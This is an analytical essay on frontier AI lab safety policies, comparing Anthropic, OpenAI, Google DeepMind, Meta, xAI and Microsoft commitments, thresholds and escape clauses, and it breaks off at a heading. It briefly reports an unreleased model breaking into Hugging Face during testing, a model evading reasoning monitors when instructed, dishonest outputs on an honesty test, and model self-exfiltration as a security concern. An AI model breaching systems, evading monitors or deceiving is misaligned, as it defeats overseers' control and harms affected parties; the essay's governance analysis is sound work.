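The policy binds Anthropic to keep a roadmap, publish a redacted version and report whether it has met the roadmap's goals. Anthropic may change the goals, though it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it can't reach it. By April 2026 it had met two goals, launching the moonshot security projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Both were fairly easy, and Anthropic then replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

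The promise to publish risk reports is firmer. Anthropic must issue one every three to six months, covering every model it has released and certain models it uses only internally. Each report must describe what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Anyone can check whether a report appeared on time. The first came out in February 2026 and the second in August, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

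The report must also explain whether the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. This clause comes closest to replacing the old duty to stop, but it sets no limit on the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose the danger anyway, they need approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company must also publish an account of how it compares with its competitors.

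In most cases, Anthropic commits only to "work toward" external review. Review becomes compulsory when the Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version couldn't judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish anything that isn't confidential.

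Anthropic has invited reviews before its policy required them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. The review was public, but the policy attaches no consequences to such a verdict. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was done on worse terms than the policy sets for compulsory reviews. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR expected different terms in future.

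Several of the governance duties are small but definite. Anthropic must share unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year, and protect staff who report violations. It also agrees not to use contract terms that could stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. This may be the procedural promise a company would most want to break under pressure, but former employees would be well placed to expose a breach.

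Almost all of this depends on the amendment rule. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. The Trust has more influence than "consulting" suggests, because it generally elects a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its shares went on sale. But the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust.

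Anthropic amended the policy four times between February and July 2026. One change strengthened it by letting the Trust demand external review and approve the reviewers. Others moved the thresholds. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the threshold for new kinds of biological weapon at a model that could significantly help an expert-backed team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, the model must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The net effect is hard to judge, because the capability requirement became harder to meet while the damage requirement became easier.

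### Three scenarios involving competitors

What remains of the duty to stop is in Appendix A of the policy, which describes three scenarios.

In the first, Anthropic is in the lead: it has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must have a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, roughly to the standard it recommends for the industry. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument, or until it "no longer believe[s]" it has a significant lead.

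The second scenario applies when competitors are close but careful. Anthropic must have strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and again delay if necessary.

In the third case, a single competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything. This duty can rarely burden Anthropic, because it applies only when copying the safeguard is affordable.

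The first two scenarios leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all about to build highly capable models, and two of the rivals are careful but one is reckless. Neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all careful. This is the kind of race people worry about most, and Anthropic deliberately left itself free to continue in it. Neither duty applies when Anthropic is uncertain about its rivals either, because both require evidence that rivals may keep secret. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and since April it has stated explicitly that it may, but it hasn't promised to.

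The first scenario also has a built-in time limit. If Anthropic is four months ahead and stops, its lead will run out after about four months and the duty will lapse, whether or not the model is safe. Anthropic has therefore promised at most to give up its lead for safety. That is a sacrifice, because a lead is very valuable to a company, but a lab with a short lead gives up little.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

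On 10 November 2026, in the second amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In the 2 November version, it had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the three versions of the filing and found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

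There are two ways to meet it. One is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other, which Anthropic relied on, is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and looks likely to lead to further acceleration. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain overall. Because progress compounds, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

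Doubling the pace of overall progress is a high bar. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more effective labour it would take. If computing power grows at its usual pace, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, and if both matter equally, effective labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because good ideas also get harder to find, she estimates that the increase needed now is about tenfold. METR calls this doubling an early warning threshold, but if Cotra is anywhere near right, researchers will already be working many times faster when it is reached.

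Anthropic may have crossed the threshold earlier. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from its later findings that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

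Outsiders can't settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Anthropic also based its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, and as Zinner points out, the filing doesn't specify which models, how much acceleration or when. Letting a company act on expectations is sensible, since a test based on results will come late, but it makes the judgement harder to check.

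All the duties to delay in Appendix A depend on a highly capable model, meaning one that itself crosses the threshold. The day before the filing, Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks, that it did not consider the model to have crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain. A forecast about the pace of progress is therefore not enough to trigger these duties. Anthropic would also have to conclude that it will "imminently" develop such a model. Its statements about future models suggest this but do not establish it. The compulsory external review depends on the same definition, so a determination about the company as a whole may not trigger that either.

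If a highly capable model is imminent, the first scenario fits best, but Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor was near. That is hard to believe given its prospectus, in which, in Mowshowitz's reading, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in having AI improve AI. The second scenario requires strong evidence that all the leading rivals are safe, and nothing made public in November provides it. The third could apply at any time but wouldn't force a delay. On the public evidence, then, Anthropic met its most serious threshold but was not clearly required to pause. The company said only that it was still "evaluating the implications".

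Anthropic decides whether its lead is significant. The policy refers to what "we" believe and doesn't define a significant lead in months or test scores. The Responsible Scaling Officer uses judgement to interpret the policy, and decides with the chief executive whether to proceed. The board and the Trust get a formal say only if the company justifies proceeding by comparing itself with competitors. An executive who wanted to avoid a delay could rate competitors' progress generously, and the people who know enough to object are mostly employees.

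### Did version 3 break a promise?

Anthropic's main reason for rewriting the policy is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful lab pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other labs to act together, but the US government turned towards competitiveness and growth.

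The second reason is that the thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models helped people with biological work, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The third reason is that no company could meet the higher safety levels alone. RAND had described its top level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

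An argument from incentives also supports the change. If declaring a threshold crossed means halting the company's main business, the people who make the declaration have a strong incentive to find the evidence insufficient. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Mowshowitz, a critic of the change, expects such behaviour from labs in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thinks that if a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, they will rewrite the threshold or find a way to ignore it. His remedy, the opposite of Karnofsky's, is for labs to honour thresholds even when they seem not to matter.

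In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the revision as a question of trust. He notes that Anthropic gave up many commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and he asks how much the company had benefited from people who acted on those promises. For example, a researcher might have chosen Anthropic over another lab because of the pause, or a legislator might have thought a law less urgent, and they can't get back what they gave. The blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* is harsher. It calls the pause the only commitment in version 1 that bound the company, and notes that after dropping it Anthropic raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's and filed to go public. That order of events is consistent with a company dropping a promise before it became expensive to keep, but it is equally consistent with Anthropic's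 account that it wanted to change the policy before it reached the higher levels.

Karnofsky thinks the old strategy of specific commitments was a mistake, and prefers ambitious goals. His defence that Anthropic could always revise the policy has some merit. Anthropic changed the rules openly, by its own procedure, and no public evidence shows that it released a model its policy barred at the time, so in that narrow sense it didn't break its word.

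But the escape clause was about competitors who failed to keep similar commitments, and Anthropic didn't claim to be using it. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation in which it would pause alone while others raced ahead "has not yet arisen". Even a close reader of the old policy and its escape clause could reasonably have expected the promise to last until it arose. Anthropic withdrew the promise before then, when its own tests could barely rule out a threshold. The critics are right that this defeated a fair expectation, even if no sentence of the policy forbade it.

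In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its automated-research threshold, which is some evidence on the argument from incentives. It had narrowed the threshold in July, adding that steady or slowing progress wouldn't count even if AI made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. It still declared the threshold met, although METR's researchers were divided and few outsiders could have contradicted a denial. This was more candid than Mowshowitz predicted, but it is also what one would expect once a declaration no longer stops anything. Version 2 also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and crossing it would have required stronger safeguards before Anthropic could go on. The new policy probably made it easier for Anthropic to admit where it stood, because it removed most of what the admission used to require.

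### The clauses by class

No clause in version 3.4 burdens only Anthropic's rivals, so the table lists no other-binding demands. The industry recommendations count as a rule for all only in the form Anthropic prefers, in which third parties judge the safety of every relevant frontier developer.

| Clause | Class | Who judges | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Self-binding commitment | Anthropic, in its risk reports | No weakening of present safeguards |
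| Publish a risk report every three to six months | Self-binding commitment | Anyone, as to timing | Disclosure and an explanation, but no limit on risk |
| Get external review of a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model | Self-binding commitment | Anthropic decides whether it applies | A published review, with no duty to act on it |
| Leave staff free to raise safety concerns | Self-binding commitment | Current and former staff | No gagging terms in contracts |
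| Commission a yearly check of procedures | Self-binding commitment | An outside reviewer | A check of process, not of safety |
| Complete the security, logging and testing projects | Public goal | Anthropic grades itself | Progress reports |
| Seek external review of all risk reports | Public goal | Anthropic | Nothing definite |
| Contain catastrophic risk while clearly ahead | Competitor-contingent commitment | Anthropic | Delay, until the lead is gone |
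| Match rivals when all of them are careful | Competitor-contingent commitment | Anthropic | Delay, until protections match |
| Copy a rival's better and affordable safeguard | Competitor-contingent commitment | Anthropic | Significant effort, not necessarily delay |
| Consider pausing in other cases | Public goal | Anthropic | Nothing definite |
| Have third parties judge frontier developers' safety arguments | Rule for all, if it becomes law | Third parties | Nothing until governments act |

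## What do the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other labs bind them to do?

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow themselves to take a competitor's weak safeguards into account when they set their own. Most of the leading labs promise to hold back a dangerous model in some circumstances, but they differ on what triggers the promise, who can waive it and whether it covers development or only release.

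METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements appear in each of the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development, but only six set conditions for both. xAI, Amazon and the South Korean company Naver set them only for deployment, while the chipmaker NVIDIA and the start-up Magic set them only for development.

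A count like this records whether a policy contains a clause but doesn't measure how strong the clause is. For example, METR reviewed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still had the duty to pause that version 3 mostly removed. METR's list of twelve companies with published policies includes no Chinese labs, though they may have internal rules.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In August 2026 OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, but it does not appear to have published a replacement since.

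OpenAI sets two thresholds in each risk area. It rates a model High if the model significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping someone with a basic technical background make a known biological weapon. It rates a model Critical if the model creates a new kind of danger. One test for Critical in cybersecurity is whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

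OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model must also have such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified what would meet a Critical standard, it is to "halt further development". However, OpenAI itself writes the standard that ends the halt, and it lists the instruction to halt under the heading of "guidelines".

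OpenAI introduced this version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advertising "stronger requirements" for minimising risk. A critic replied in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that the safeguards work. The critic is right that OpenAI sets no such threshold. OpenAI gives pages of examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but warns readers not to treat the examples as a definitive list. The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the board can reverse the decision.

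In February 2026, a dispute arose over how OpenAI interpreted its own safety rules when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated High for cybersecurity. That rating calls for safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) before large-scale internal use. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule only for models that could also act alone for long periods.

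The framework offers a little support for OpenAI's reading, since its description of the cyber risk mentions long-range autonomy. But the list of requirements beside that description doesn't mention it, and elsewhere OpenAI requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model rated High in any area. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was clear, and their argument is stronger than OpenAI's. No independent body could settle the dispute before the release, so OpenAI's reading prevailed.

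### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's policy has an escape clause in its section on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust" the safeguards it requires in that area, subject to four conditions.

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. If the rival has released its model, outsiders could check OpenAI's claim by testing how readily the model gives dangerous help. But the clause also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released. Hardly anyone outside the rival would know what such a system can do or how well the company guards it.

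OpenAI must also conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It makes this assessment itself and sets no numerical threshold for "meaningfully". The assessment compares two possible futures, so an outsider would struggle to prove OpenAI wrong even with full access to its evidence.

The next condition is that OpenAI publicly acknowledge relaxing its safeguards, which is easy to check if it does so. If it relaxed them quietly, outsiders would have to notice a change in the product or hear about it from staff.

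Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to validate that claim, though it doesn't say with whom. Independent testers could try the same jailbreaks on both companies' models, and the rival would have good reason to dispute a result that made it look careless. Protection against theft is much harder to compare, because neither company can publish the details without helping thieves.

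OpenAI has since let outsiders see more of its own side of such a comparison. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They could report on whether OpenAI had weakened a safeguard, but they wouldn't learn from this work what a rival was doing.

OpenAI could also accept weaker safeguards because of a careless competitor without invoking the escape clause. When its internal safety group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor is "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning which dangerous models other companies have released and how well they seem to have protected them. OpenAI doesn't have to announce that this affected the judgement, or keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, as it would under the escape clause.

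Under the sorting rules, OpenAI's promise not to deploy an inadequately protected model is a competitor-contingent commitment. Its promise to halt development is too, because the escape clause also covers Critical systems.

### What "halt" meant in practice

The first test of the Critical threshold came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue.

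Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The Critical threshold explains only part of this slowdown, because the two-week pause followed a separate incident in which a different unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

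OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra. Some training and testing continued throughout August under the new controls. OpenAI could reply that the clause requires a halt only until it has specified Critical safeguards, and that it specified them as it went along. On that reading, the clause forbids only unprotected development. That is still a constraint, and OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from the new security requirements. But the framework contained no Critical standard that outsiders could check the safeguards against, so OpenAI decided both what was needed and whether it had done enough.

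In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI broke no commitment, because it had stated only an expectation. Updating the framework earlier would have let it set the standard before it had a particular model waiting for release.

The decision to release Astra also required judgement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as better aligned and harder to jailbreak than its predecessor. It also discloses that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of trouble, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was low enough. Because the policy doesn't set a required level of assurance, critics who disagree with that conclusion can't show that it broke the policy.

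OpenAI has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with Californian and European law. It covers much smaller harms than the first, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and makes no exception for cases where rivals are careless. It also commits to publish material changes to the policy within 30 days. However, the framework does not explicitly require OpenAI to halt development, and OpenAI again decides what risk is acceptable.

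### Google DeepMind's advice to the whole field

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, is the newest version listed on the company's web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.1 added a lower set of thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe.

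For each critical level, Google DeepMind recommends a security level for protecting the model's weights from theft, based on RAND's five-level scale. Models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation should have level 2 security with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. A model that has substantially accelerated AI progress should have level 3. A model that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost, should have level 4.

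Google DeepMind addresses these recommendations to "the field of frontier AI", which includes itself. It says they will work only if the entire field applies them, and that the field as a whole must take on level 4. More generally, it says that some of its safeguards would effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

Expensive security at Google achieves little if a similar model is poorly guarded elsewhere, because a thief will try the least secure company that has one. This does not hold when Google is ahead, since its own security may then be all that prevents a thief from getting the capability. Google DeepMind notes that security also has to stop a model from copying itself out of the company, and weak security at a rival does not reduce that danger.

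Google DeepMind does not promise to follow the recommendations, which would bind it tightly if it did. It will accept a model if the security reaches the recommended level "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". It can make that assessment because the security matches what other companies apply to similar models, or because the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. OpenAI's escape clause requires it to keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival and announce the change, while Google DeepMind only has to match other developers and doesn't have to tell anyone.

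Rivals also affect Google DeepMind's safeguards against misuse. If another company has released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may count this as evidence that its own release would add little risk. It calls for misuse safeguards only before external deployment, not for internal use or further development. Its rules are stricter for models that could automate AI research. For these models, the rules also cover high-risk internal use and don't list rivals' safeguards among the factors Google DeepMind may weigh.

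Google DeepMind's policy does not explicitly commit the company to stop developing a model. The closest provision is the security test, which a model must pass before the company deems the risk acceptable for further development. As written, the test would stop development of a model with inadequate security, but Google DeepMind can find the security adequate on the grounds just described.

It is also unclear who would make that decision, because the policy refers only to "the appropriate governance function" and names no person or committee. The analysis in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises the higher security standard but finds the new governance section thin and external accountability limited. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind "aim[s]" to share relevant information with governments, which makes disclosure a public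 goal.

Google's update to its Deep Think system in February 2026 shows how much depends on a lab's own judgement. The updated system scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks safety policies, that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing risk evaluations applied. It later said it had also run further tests and found the system safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on that model. Under version 3.1 of the policy, even a large jump in performance requires a new assessment only if Google DeepMind believes the jump could undermine the case for the model's safety.

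### Meta, xAI and Microsoft

METR's comparison quotes the policies of three other large American developers as they stood in December 2025. Meta's has the firmest wording on development, saying "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't mitigate the risk. But the policy covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and its thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same thing, Meta could argue that its own model didn't uniquely enable anything. Its promise therefore looks competitor-contingent, even without an explicit escape clause.

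OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this problem in their thresholds for biological weapons. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. A competitor's careless release can't make a model look less dangerous by either measure, although it can still affect the safeguards a lab applies once a model reaches the threshold.

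xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relies more than most on numbers. This should make its policy easier to enforce, yet xAI describes them as thresholds that it "may utilize". Gallagher reports one clear limit, from August 2025: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49 per cent. The precise number let outsiders see the problem within days, but it didn't prevent the release.

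Microsoft takes roughly the opposite approach, sorting models into low, medium, high and critical risk using verbal descriptions, which it thinks offer more flexibility while the science is young. Its policy covers weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and METR lists it among the policies with conditions for halting both deployment and development. Verbal thresholds would make it harder for an outsider to show that Microsoft had missed one.

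### The policies compared

The labs also disagree about how much AI must speed up AI research before it counts as dangerous. Anthropic's threshold is double the previous pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical rating requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's first level is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but it gives no figure. A lab moving at three times its old pace would have passed Anthropic's threshold, might have passed Google DeepMind's, and would be well short of OpenAI's speed criterion.

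The table applies the seven questions to each lab's main promise to hold back a model. "Cannot tell" marks points that neither METR's comparison nor the public record settles. The last column excludes the laws that now make some of these policies enforceable.

| Lab | Who must act? | Depends on others? | Forbids anything it would otherwise do? | Who bears the cost? | Who judges? | Who can change it? | What follows a breach? |
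|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes, by two routes | Probably, since it delayed parts of Astra's development | OpenAI, but less if rivals are lax | The chief executive, whom the board can overrule | The chief executive, whom the board can overrule | Unspecified "corrective action" |
| Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Yes, for security and misuse | Cannot tell | Google DeepMind, but less if rivals are lax | An unnamed "governance function" | Google, after internal review | None stated |
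| Meta | Meta | Probably, through "uniquely enable" | Cannot tell | Meta | Meta | Meta | Cannot tell |
| xAI | xAI | No, for the limit on lying | Not when xAI first had to apply it | xAI | xAI | xAI | No visible penalty in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Cannot tell |

### Can the least careful lab set the standard for everyone?

The argument for escape clauses is that one lab halting may not make anyone safer if careless rivals carry on. Anthropic gave this argument for version 3 of its policy, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that competitors were "blazing ahead".

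Gallagher objects that rules companies write for themselves "will converge on the weakest rules". Escape clauses could allow this. Suppose three labs have similar models, and their safeguards rate 9, 7 and 3 out of 10. If the first two may match a careless rival, both can drop to 3. Under OpenAI's stricter wording, they would have to stay just above 3. In both cases the lab that promised least sets the standard, and if its safeguards fall to 2, the others can weaken theirs again.

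Each lab could pass its own test at each step. Once the third lab's model is available to terrorists, a second badly protected model adds little danger, so the first two labs can each truthfully say that relaxing their safeguards changes almost nothing. If the third lab then repairs its safeguards, the danger ought to fall, but the other two are both near 3 and each can cite the other as a reason to stay there. OpenAI's wording offers some protection against this. It must "keep" its safeguards above the rival's, so it would have to improve them when the rival did, unless it could find another careless lab to cite. Google DeepMind has no comparable duty.

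The argument for an escape clause is strongest for misuse, because someone looking for help with a weapon will go to whichever model gives it. It is weaker for accidents inside a lab, because each careless lab adds its own chance of one. Suppose a careless lab has a 3 per cent chance each year of losing control of a model, a careful lab has a 1 per cent chance, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is just under 4 per cent. If the careful lab lowers its standards to match, the chance rises to nearly 6 per cent. A rival's recklessness is therefore a poor excuse for lowering standards against accidents, and Google DeepMind is right to leave rivals' safeguards off the list for models that automate AI research. OpenAI's escape clause covers everything, including self-improving AI, but its condition on overall risk, if applied honestly, should usually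 rule out using the clause there.

Labs may also need these clauses less than they fear. OpenAI released Astra broadly 27 days after its first warning about the model, and it did not cite a rival's conduct in any of its announcements about it. A delay of that length is unlikely to let a rival take the lead. No lab has yet faced a year-long halt, which would be a much harder test.

There is little evidence that a chain of escape clauses has lowered standards. Gallagher's cases show labs reading their rules generously, missing their own limits or rewriting them, but no lab in these cases says it copied a rival's weaker safeguards. Anthropic came closest when it blamed its revision on the lack of similar commitments at other labs. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind can take rivals' safeguards into account without announcing it, so a gradual decline could go unnoticed.

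Labs could break the chain by tying their safeguards to a fixed standard, as OpenAI ties its biological threshold to the tools available in 2021. Gallagher proposes that an outside body write the standard, as in American accounting, where a private board sets the rules under a federal regulator. A lab that thought a careless rival had made the rules pointless would then have to persuade that body to change them for everyone.

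## Whom do pledges signed by several labs bind?

Escape clauses exist because a lab fears having to stop alone. It would have less to fear if its rivals made the same promise, as they do in a joint pledge. The leading labs have signed three joint pledges since 2023: the White House commitments of that year, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The firm clauses in all three are mutual commitments, but the companies made them to governments and the public, not to one another. Signing gave no lab a right to inspect a rival, or a remedy if a rival broke its promise.

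### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the companies promised to have people attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-made audio and images, report publicly on what their models could do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

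The July text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others then released. A company that stayed behind the frontier could therefore sign without changing anything. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. The promises were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies didn't say how they would decide whether to release a model. The companies promised to release weights "only when intended", which covers theft and accidental release but not a reckless decision to release. They also didn't say how red-teaming results would affect a launch, so a company could launch a model despite alarming results without breaking its word.

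The leading labs had already done much of this. OpenAI, for instance, had hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The most visible change was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it only five days after the July announcement, so they had probably planned it already.

### Did the companies keep the 2023 commitments?

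Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and gave a company one point for every indicator that its public documents showed it had met. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, including blog posts, research papers, model documentation and safety policies. They searched for these documents by hand and with an AI search engine. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

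Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the highest score, 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, and the average was 53.3. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 per cent and the other ten companies 40.7. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect that the first group already worked in ways closer to the commitments, in which case the highest scores partly reflect how little those companies had to change.

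The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in its abstract and 22.9 per cent in its results. The second figure can't be right, because the other five companies scored no more than 66.7 per cent each, so the average can't be more than 20.8 per cent.

The highest score, 92.2 per cent, was for marking AI-made audio and images, but it was raised by the half of the companies that made no models of that kind and passed automatically. The other half averaged 83.9 per cent. Every company earned a point for joining a forum to share information, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government itself.

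The study's main limit is that it counts only public evidence. The companies had promised to publish material under just one of the eight commitments, so a company that scored zero may have done the work without disclosing it. This matters most for security, where the researchers accept that full disclosure could help thieves. Apple's score is therefore weak evidence that it behaved badly, though it does mean that outsiders had almost no evidence to check its conduct.

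A point can also mislead, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two charities, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. A point also doesn't show that a company acted because of the pledge.

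### The Seoul commitments of 2024

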